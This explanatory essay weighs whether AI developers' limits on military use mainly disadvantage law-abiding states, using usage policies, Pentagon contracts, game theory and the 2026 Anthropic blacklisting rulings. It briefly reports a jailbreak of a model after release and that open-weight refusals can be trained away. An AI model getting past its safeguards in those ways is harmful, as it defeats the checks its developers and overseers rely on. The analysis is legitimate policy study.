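# Do developer limits on military AI mainly disadvantage law-abiding states?

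## What limits do AI developers set on military and dual-use work, and whom do they bind?

Developer limits are restrictions that an artificial intelligence (AI) company places on who may use its models, or for what. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, code, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on their own. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. The technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military, or both protective and harmful, applications. For example, a model that can help engineers find and repair a flaw in a power company's software can also help an attacker find that flaw.

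Governments mostly buy these systems from private companies. In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, said in an interview on the talk show TBPN that building leading models costs so much that a company must sell to everyone, and that even the Pentagon is a small customer. A company with many other customers can attach conditions to its sales. Critics object that the conditions bind only governments that buy openly and keep contracts, so the capability ends up with those who do neither.

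### The forms a limit takes

Companies restrict their models through usage policies, contract clauses, technical safeguards, and release only to selected users. These methods differ in how much they rely on the customer's honesty.

A usage policy sets the default rules for every customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, forbids customers to design or test weapons, write software for targeting or fire control, or mount weapons on drones. A separate rule against tracking people without their consent also excludes battlefield management. An arms maker may still use Claude for its payroll, because Anthropic bars no industry as such. The company monitors use and can warn, throttle, suspend or cut off an offender. It also reserves the right to tailor the restrictions in contracts with some governments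 to their public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A government with a negotiated contract may therefore face much looser restrictions than a drone start-up, which must follow the full policy.

A contract clause binds only the customer that signs it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the wording agreed with the Pentagon. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On 2 March 2026 the parties added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, and the department confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. OpenAI can end the contract if it learns that the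 government has broken the terms.

OpenAI uses technical safeguards to check whether customers follow its limits, and these work even if a customer doesn't intend to comply. It runs the models it supplies to the Pentagon only on cloud servers, operates its own classifiers (programs that screen traffic for forbidden uses) and has security-cleared employees working alongside the users. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, so a cloud-only service cannot power one. That holds for a drone that must keep choosing targets after an enemy jams its radio, but it is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected to a server.

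Users also find jailbreaks that get a model past its restrictions. Someone apparently found one shortly after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in mid-2026, as Thompson recounts in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. The US government, meanwhile, has turned against safeguards that vendors control. A memorandum President Trump signed in June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A developer that updates its classifiers whenever it sees fit is arguably modifying such a system without approval.

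Finally, some developers release certain capabilities only to selected users. Anthropic's real-time safeguards block some cybersecurity and biology requests, and professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program to have those safeguards adjusted. In the spring of 2026, the company withheld an entire model, Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability.

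### Limits on purposes and limits on people

The critics' claim depends more on what a limit targets than on its form. Use limits forbid a purpose, such as fully autonomous weapons, for all customers, while access limits exclude certain users regardless of purpose.

Anthropic sets both kinds of limit. Its best-known access limit dates from September 2025, when its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic's stated reasons were that such firms could build applications that end up serving hostile militaries and intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to train rival models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that cutting off firms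 linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

A ban on autonomous weapons formally covers every customer, but in practice it affects the Pentagon, which asked for uses the ban rules out, and not the Chinese army, which has no contract with Anthropic to break. The ownership rule doesn't restrict the Pentagon and falls on suspected adversaries. The complaint that limits hurt the law-abiding therefore applies mainly to use limits, and an example of one kind of limit proves little about the other.

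Access limits can still cut off users in allied countries, as one set by a government rather than a developer did in mid-2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Even when a limit is in force, it may change little about who has the capability, because of leakage or substitution. Leakage occurs when a restricted good or capability reaches those the restriction was meant to exclude. Anthropic tightened its ownership rule because companies from restricted regions kept gaining access to Claude, partly through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Substitution occurs when a customer refused by one supplier gets an equivalent from another. When Anthropic would not drop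 two use limits in early 2026, its American competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms. Leakage mostly undermines limits on access, while substitution can undermine limits on access or use and helps both friends and adversaries.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

All of these limits depend on the developer keeping its model to itself. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which means they publish the large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that makes up a trained model, so that anyone can run and alter it. Users run the downloaded weights on their own machines, so the developer can't see their requests, screen them with a classifier or suspend their accounts. Users can also weaken the model's safeguards by training it further. The developer may attach a licence that forbids military use, but compliance depends on the user's good faith, and deleting the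 original file does not remove the copies.

Secrecy does not fully remove the problem. The programmer antirez, who supports open models, points out that a closed model is a few terabytes of data that one malicious insider with access could leak. He adds that developers release open models only after testing, and after similarly capable models have been on sale for some time. That delay is the lag between a capability appearing at the leading developers and appearing where no limit applies. If the lag is long, a limit has real effect for a while even if the capability eventually leaks. Thompson thinks the lag is short enough to threaten the leading companies' business, because open models, mainly Chinese ones, are distilled from each new generation and turn it into a cheap commodity.

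### The claim in its strongest form

The critics' case rests on the fact that a use limit stops only a customer that applies openly, states its purpose truthfully and accepts the answer. A compliant state, one that obtains AI by open contract and keeps to the terms, is such a customer. A state that steals a model's weights, buys through a front company or runs an open-weight model avoids the limit. If the forbidden use has military value and rivals can put AI to the same use after a short lag, the limit sets the compliant state back and leaves its rivals where they would have been anyway.

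A developer's limits cause more trouble when a military depends on its model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) he was alarmed that a guardrail or refusal might take effect during a war and "we left our people at risk". Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only model authorised for classified settings. Michael also argues that exceptions cannot fix a bad rule. By his account, in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he asked Anthropic about a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, and the company offered an exception. He raised a drone swarm, and it offered another. He concluded that nobody can list in advance what a military will need over twenty years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

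The claim that developer limits mainly disadvantage law-abiding states raises two questions, which may have different answers: who holds the capability after a developer sets a limit, and how the limit affects later agreements. The first depends on leakage, substitution and lag. On the second, a limit that binds only one side resembles unilateral restraint, the giving up of a weapon or practice without a matching commitment from rivals. Sceptics expect such a limit to waste a bargaining chip. Defenders hope for reciprocation, in which a rival responds with matching restraint. If rivals do not reciprocate, defenders hope the limit will work as a costly signal, an action that shows intent because an actor without that intent would find the sacrifice too great, or will help to establish a norm, a shared expectation about proper conduct whether or not a law states it.

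A developer's limit on military work could help bring about an agreement even if it doesn't keep the capability from anyone. If three competitors immediately take over the work a developer refuses, the refusal may still push a legislature to act. Conversely, a limit that does slow the developer's own side might leave a rival with no reason to negotiate.

### Who holds which view

US defence officials combine the argument about rivals with one about who has the authority to limit military AI. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race, demands models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and orders officials to write "any lawful use" into AI service contracts within 180 days. Michael told DefenseScoop that he wants guardrails, so long as companies tune them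 to lawful military work, but he objects to companies adding rules beyond those Congress has passed, which he calls undemocratic. That objection would apply even if no rival had any AI, so evidence about leakage cannot settle it.

Developers disagree about limits on military use. Anthropic refuses mass domestic surveillance because it considers it incompatible with democratic values. It refuses fully autonomous weapons on the narrower ground that today's models are not reliable enough, and concedes that such weapons may eventually be critical to national defence. If the company is right about reliability, a compliant state loses little for now when the model is withheld. Michael replies that he needs a supplier who will still be there when the technology works. OpenAI names the same two red lines and adds a third, high-stakes automated decisions, yet it signed a contract for "all lawful purposes".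 Anthropic did not, and a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's resulting ban on the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Arms-control advocates generally want the limits in statute or treaty, so that changing suppliers cannot undo them. Supporters of open models doubt that a few companies can act as gatekeepers. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* summarises Thompson's argument that the incentives to build competing models are too strong, and that the best defence against AI is more AI. The Indian think tank also criticises AI companies, saying that by comparing AI to nuclear weapons for years, they gave governments the better claim to control it.

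On TBPN, Thompson said that one-sided restrictions invite very bad outcomes for whoever imposes them, because states will not tolerate a private rival to their power. He insisted that he was predicting this, not endorsing it. He also distrusts access limits between states, arguing that China has less reason to leave Taiwan's chip factories standing if it is cut off from them. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by the economics blogger Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, takes a middle position. Ball thinks private firms probably should not impose policy terms on the military, but that the proper response was to cancel the contract, not to threaten the company.

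### What counts as law-abiding

The term "law-abiding state" is unclear for surveillance because what counts as lawful use is unsettled. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a profile of anyone. Anthropic argues that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Thompson, who sides with the government on who should decide, also sees a gap, since surveillance laws were written on the assumption that watching people took effort. The gap also mattered in the negotiations, where Michael complained that Anthropic would not let the department bulk-collect public information on people, something a government can press for without breaking the law.

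The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the executive can rewrite it. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of Defense's summary. It prohibits no particular weapon system, as Breaking Defense (2023) noted when the department last revised it. On 5 June 2026 the president ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

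OpenAI holds that its contract fixes today's laws and policies in place even if the government changes them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compares the published wording with Supreme Court precedent and the standard treatise on American contract law, and concludes that it appears not to do this. The contract's text partly supports that conclusion. It cites the directive by date where it requires testing, but the sentence on human control applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires such control, and gives no date. If the department stopped requiring human control, that sentence would no longer forbid anything.

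Congress may narrow the gap. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would put the "human judgment" requirement into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A June text from the U.S. Senate (2026) pairs continuous human oversight with a policy of using military AI as widely as practicable. Even a statute would leave room for dispute, because governments have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

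Anthropic justifies excluding companies under Chinese control partly on the grounds that Chinese law can compel them to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. This concern is about companies that obey the law, so being law-abiding does not distinguish friends from adversaries either.

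## When does holding back alone leave the cautious side weaker?

A developer limit weakens a compliant state against its rival, as critics claim, if and only if that state loses more from it than the rival does. Each state's loss is v(1 − s), where v is the value to that state of whatever the limit withholds and s is the share of that value the state recovers through leakage or substitution.

The first example, which uses invented numbers, is an access limit. A developer bars companies controlled from the rival state from using a model that would be worth 100 points to each side. The compliant state still gets 90 points, losing 10 because identity checks slow its users and the rule blocks some firms in allied countries. The rival gets 60 points through front companies and open-weight models, losing 40. The limit therefore improves the compliant state's position relative to its rival by 30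 points.

Now suppose the developer instead forbids fully autonomous weapons, and the rival never used its model. The compliant state again recovers 90% of the weapon's value, this time by turning to a competing developer, and the rival loses nothing. Here the critics are right that the law-abiding side bears the whole loss, but that loss is 10% of the weapon's value.

The loss depends heavily on how many developers adopt the same ban. If only one refuses, a military can buy elsewhere. If every capable developer in the compliant state refuses, s falls to zero and the loss rises from 10 to 100. The critics' complaint is therefore strongest when a limit spreads through the industry, as its defenders want, unless the rival's developers adopt it too.

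The effect of a limit also depends on timing. If a replacement takes six months to arrive and then works as well as the original, the state recovers 75% of the value over two years and loses 25%. All of that loss falls in the first six months, so the two-year average understates the harm if a war starts then. A rival's share also rises with time, even if it steals nothing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. An access limit therefore delays a rival, but nobody can say with much confidence for how long.

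The value v has to account for reliability. Suppose an autonomous weapon is worth 100 when it works and −200 when it fails, for instance by striking its own side. If it works seven times in ten, its expected value is 70 − 60 = 10, and a state that recovers 90% of this loses only 1 point. If it works six times in ten, its expected value is −20, and the state is better off without it. A state that switches to a competitor's equally unreliable model still takes on most of that expected loss. Anthropic makes this kind of argument for withholding Claude from fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replies that it needs a supplier who will be there when the technology works, which in effect means that v will rise. In this example, v would reach 94 at a success rate of 98%.

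### What the rival does in return

The formula holds the rival's behaviour fixed. But a weapon is usually worth more to a state whose rival lacks it, and a rival may answer restraint with restraint of its own. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple games for this situation. In each, two states decide whether to restrain themselves or to arm, and neither knows the other's decision in advance. The payoffs to one of the states might look like this:

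| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 3 in the assurance game, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, a state does best if both sides hold back, and it arms only out of fear that the other side will. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, holding back alone 0, arming alone 3, and mutual arming 2. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when p is above 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60% does better by arming, even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back.

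In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whether its rival holds back (5 points instead of 4) or arms (2 instead of 0), so no degree of trust makes restraint worthwhile in a single round. When states deal with each other for decades, the threat of later punishment can make restraint worthwhile, but only if a betrayed state can detect the betrayal and survive it.

Much of the disagreement over one-sided restraint is about which game the states are playing. Someone who describes military AI as a race, as the American defence secretary does, usually assumes that the winner keeps a lasting advantage, which puts the payoff for arming alone at 5. Someone who thinks the lead would be brief, or that unreliable weapons would start wars by accident, has reason to put it nearer 3.

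Neither game directly models a developer's limit, because the players are states. If one company refuses and a competitor supplies the same capability, the state has armed anyway. The limit can still matter if it delays the state's access to the capability or changes the rival's estimate of p.

### Signals and their costs

A rival has little reason to believe a promise of restraint that requires no sacrifice, since a state planning to break the promise would make it too. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to send costly signals. They can sink costs, by giving up something now that they will not get back, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in when the cost falls and whether it depends on later conduct, so two further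 combinations are possible.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a military base abroad |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining the base year after year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only on breaking its word | A public pledge that voters will punish a leader for breaking |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which make a threatened war cheaper to fight |

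Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. The country had incurred or promised a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible only at 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2. However, the experiment tested threats, and a developer limit would have to work as an assurance.

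Assurances seem to be harder to make credible than threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons. First, a weak but rising state has to behave well whatever its plans, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it will do once it is strong. American observers had trouble judging China's intentions in the early 2000s because China had good reason to cooperate with American-led institutions even if it meant to overturn them later. Second, a sincere state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival becomes more exposed to all the others, whereas a state that really means to fight loses nothing by publicly vowing to. Third, outsiders often cannot tell which issue a cooperative act is about.

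Developer limits have trouble on this last point. Anthropic's reasons for its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance have little to do with China, so a Chinese official who learned of them would know little more about American intentions towards his country. The company's rule against Chinese-controlled customers was expensive enough to be a strong signal, but it signalled suspicion.

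A costly signal also reveals the intent of whoever bears the cost. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business by keeping its two use limits, and the American government responded by blacklisting the company. A foreign observer could reasonably conclude that the government wants the capability without the limits. Observers abroad sometimes treat an American company as an arm of the state. A Columbia University dissertation by Xiao (2025) found that Chinese military researchers drew such connections when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at Go. But such connections give observers more reason to credit Washington with a company's capabilities than with limits it has publicly rejected.

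Domestic politics makes it harder still for a government to bind itself. Voters often dislike concessions to an adversary, so a leader who takes one back may lose little support. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. The evidence is mixed, though. Takei (2025) concluded from a survey experiment that a state's concern for its international reputation can make assurances credible.

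### Small steps first

If a large concession is too risky and one that gives up nothing is worthless, a state might start with something in between. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed such a plan in the early 1960s. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries them out on schedule, without waiting for a deal. It invites the other side to respond in kind and takes larger steps if that happens, but keeps enough force in reserve to stop or retaliate if the other side takes advantage. States tried such steps more than once during the Cold War.

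In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) later worked out why they might succeed. He showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version in which the first round is worth only a fraction of the second. Each state is either benign or hostile and doesn't know the other's type. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while a hostile state gets 1 and 2. Both types get 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if the other side exploits them.

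These payoffs determine the right size for the first step. Let t be the chance that the other state is benign, and let α be the size of the first round relative to the second.

- A hostile state that pretends to be benign gives up α in the first round, whichever type it meets. In return it has a chance t of gaining 2 by exploiting a trusting partner in the second round. It will not bother to pretend if α is greater than 2t.
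- A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains α if it meets another benign state and loses α if it meets a hostile one. It also has a chance t of earning 2 from cooperation in the second round. If t is below one half, the step is worth taking as long as α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

With t at 20%, the first round has to be worth between 40% and about 67% of the second. A smaller step wouldn't distinguish a benign state from a hostile one, because both would take it, and a larger step is too dangerous even for a benign state. With t at 10%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. These ranges are consistent with Kydd's conclusion that a suitable step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other, but very distrustful states have few suitable steps to choose from.

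Real people do worse than the model predicts. When Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play the game in a laboratory, middle-sized first rounds built the most trust, as Kydd expected. But the effect was much smaller than predicted, players often failed to cooperate even when both were benign, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. States have intelligence services and more time to think than the volunteers did, but they also have more to lose.

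A developer limit is like one of Osgood's steps in that the company announces it publicly without waiting for a deal, but the limit normally doesn't depend on what the rival state does. Neither of Anthropic's two refusals would broaden if China adopted a similar ban, or lapse if it didn't. Only a government could run the kind of exchange Osgood had in mind, perhaps using its developers' limits as opening steps.

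Each side would also need to see whether the other had taken its step. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors would have nothing comparable to measure for AI, since the same chips can run a permitted model or a forbidden one. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind, and that lasting restraint therefore requires international verification.

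Barnett also argues for restraint on grounds that do not depend on trust. Some developments are almost impossible to reverse, such as releasing a catastrophically dangerous model or discovering a more efficient way to train one. But a state that refuses inspections can accept them later, and a state that holds back for too long can start again. This is a good argument as long as the state can catch up. It weakens if a small lead in AI grows by itself because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

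### When power and intentions change

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the hardest version of this problem. They imagine that the United States may develop AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else does, and that other governments fear it would use this advantage to destroy them as independent states. A rival might start a war before that could happen. Patell and Guest doubt that such a decisive advantage is technically possible, but point out that the fear alone could be dangerous. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to exploit its advantage.

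They identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that a signal sent today has to remain convincing after the sender has become far stronger. A penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge and their aims change, perhaps especially when domination comes within reach.

In their model, spending money alone does not reassure a rival. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 from exploiting its advantage. A restrained government would pay up to 10 for a signal that calms its rival and avoids the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and could also exploit the advantage later. An aggressive government would make any payment a restrained one would, so the rival learns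 nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain, here 50. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. It is hard to see where so large a penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. They concede that this scheme lies far outside normal policy, and that a sufficiently powerful state might take the chips back by force.

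A signal of restraint that would otherwise work can fail if the rival thinks the government's intentions may change. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the United States exploited its advantage and 10 if the rival started a preventive war. It will hold off only while it believes the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is 10% or less.

Doubt about the technology makes reassurance easier. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that it would then use it. The combined chance is 12%, and the expected loss of 12 is worse than the cost of war. A signal that lowered the last figure to 40% would halve the expected loss to 6, and the rival would wait. The signal doesn't have to prove anything as long as it lowers the rival's estimate enough to make waiting better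 than war, which is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical under realistic uncertainty than in their worst case.

The fear of preventive war also affects which of the two games applies. If arming while the rival holds back is worth 5 but carries a one-in-four chance of an attack that leaves the state with −3, its average payoff is 3.75 − 0.75 = 3. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint makes sense if the rival is likely enough to hold back too. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree dramatically about how likely such a war is, so it is unclear how much weight this argument deserves.

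Existing developer limits do little to overcome either obstacle. Anthropic justifies its ban on autonomous weapons by saying the technology is unreliable, so a rival should not expect the ban to last once the technology becomes reliable. The human-control sentence in OpenAI's contract depends on a policy that a new administration could rewrite.

Patell and Guest also discuss a more durable arrangement, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. One form would be an AI system with a built-in use limit, so that it reliably refuses to help attack another country, even on its own government's orders. No developer can yet make a model refuse so reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The rival would also have to be sure that the government had no other powerful system without the guarantee and could not buy one from another company.

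### "If I don't, someone else will"

This last point is also a common argument against developer limits in general, that a refusal achieves nothing if a competitor will do the work anyway. The philosopher Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper first published in English in 1975, examined two uses of this excuse. A scientist might use it to justify taking a job in chemical weapons research, and defenders of British arms sales to South Africa did use it. He observed that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since someone else will always take that job too.

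The argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint that limits weaken law-abiding states. If a competitor replaces the refused model immediately and in full, s equals 1 and the compliant state loses nothing. If the refusal harms the state, it must have withheld something and so made a difference. A critic can hold both views only about different parts of the loss, for example by saying that the refusal endangers the state for six months but changes nothing after that.

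Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he does not dismiss the excuse. He rejects the familiar retort "what if everyone did that?" because a person who ignores what others will actually do can cause a disaster. His example is a country in a balance of terror that decides to disarm because it would be best if everyone did. If no other country disarms, it may be annihilated. Critics of developer limits fear the same outcome, and Glover has no stake in that dispute.

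Glover answers that the excuse usually leaves out side effects. The scientist who declines the job can do more useful research instead, which the next applicant might not have done. A refusal on principle may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. These effects are larger when the person refusing is prominent, like the philosopher and peace campaigner Bertrand Russell, whom Glover mentions. The equivalent among AI suppliers was probably Anthropic, whose model was for a time the only one authorised for classified settings.

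Small effects can also build on each other, in what Glover calls spirals. People sell a currency because others are selling it, and a small party that gains a few votes begins to look worth voting for. Refusals by AI developers could spread in this way, but so could reluctance to refuse, if competitors see the first company to refuse lose its contracts. Glover admits that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will run, so a developer that counts on one is taking a risk.

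Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on the paper, describes Glover's distinction between two kinds of threshold. An election has a sharp threshold, so a vote that does not carry a candidate across it has no effect on who wins. Electricity use during a shortage is a matter of degree, so each household that leaves a heater on lengthens the power cut by a fraction of a second. Military AI has features of both. One willing supplier is enough to give an army the capability, so a refusal by one of four may not change the outcome. But each refusal leaves fewer suppliers to bid and adapt their models, and may slightly lengthen the delay before the army gets the capability.

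Side effects can also favour accepting. Glover describes a scientist with no influence, a large family and little hope of other work, for whom taking the job may be the better choice. A careful AI developer has a different reason to accept. If someone will supply the military anyway, a company that brings its own classifiers and sends security-cleared engineers may do less harm than one that does neither. OpenAI's contract can be defended this way if its safeguards hold and the likely replacement would have been worse.

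Some people would refuse whatever the consequences. Glover calls their rule the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. A developer that refuses on this ground makes no claim about who ends up stronger, so evidence about substitution cannot prove it wrong. Glover objects that other people usually suffer when someone keeps their own hands clean. With a use limit, those people would be the soldiers who wait for a substitute or have to fight with a worse one, if v is positive and s is well below 1.

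## When a developer refuses its own government, does that government go without?

In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic over two limits on how its model could be used, and replaced the model within about seven months. The dispute is the best test so far of whether a government can replace one AI supplier with another, because two lawsuits made much of the correspondence public. The Pentagon mostly did not go without, because it kept using Claude until rival models were ready. Much of the disruption came from its own decision to ban the company altogether.

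### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, models made for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the relationship. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025.

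Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to run offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. No technical control enforced those two prohibitions. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and the monitoring program on Claude Gov could not block a request. The limits worked only if the department kept its word, which matches the critics' argument that such limits bind only the law-abiding.

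In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform planned for more than 3 million troops, civilian staff and contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January then required such a clause in all the department's AI service contracts. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the same two. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

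Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. An Anthropic executive who was there gave an undisputed account of the meeting, in which Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from sensitive military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the label treats a company as a threat to national security, while the Act would have treated it as essential.

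Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

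OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the same day that he shared Anthropic's red lines. The Pentagon had said that it didn't intend to use AI for either purpose, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The Pentagon, Anthropic and its replacement, OpenAI, therefore all disavowed the same two uses, but they disagreed about whether a company could hold the government to that.

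### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth applied the label under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
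| Ruling in 2026 | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had imposed the penalties without first giving the company a hearing. The government's entire official rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the department had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI "black box". Its remaining argument was that it could not trust this particular company.

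Lin thought the government's behaviour undercut that argument too. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's unreleased model. Lin stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked but could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

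The appeals court considered a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions were no defence. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

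Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the statute alongside words such as "sabotage", and argued that it covers only deceptive acts, not restrictions a contractor states openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

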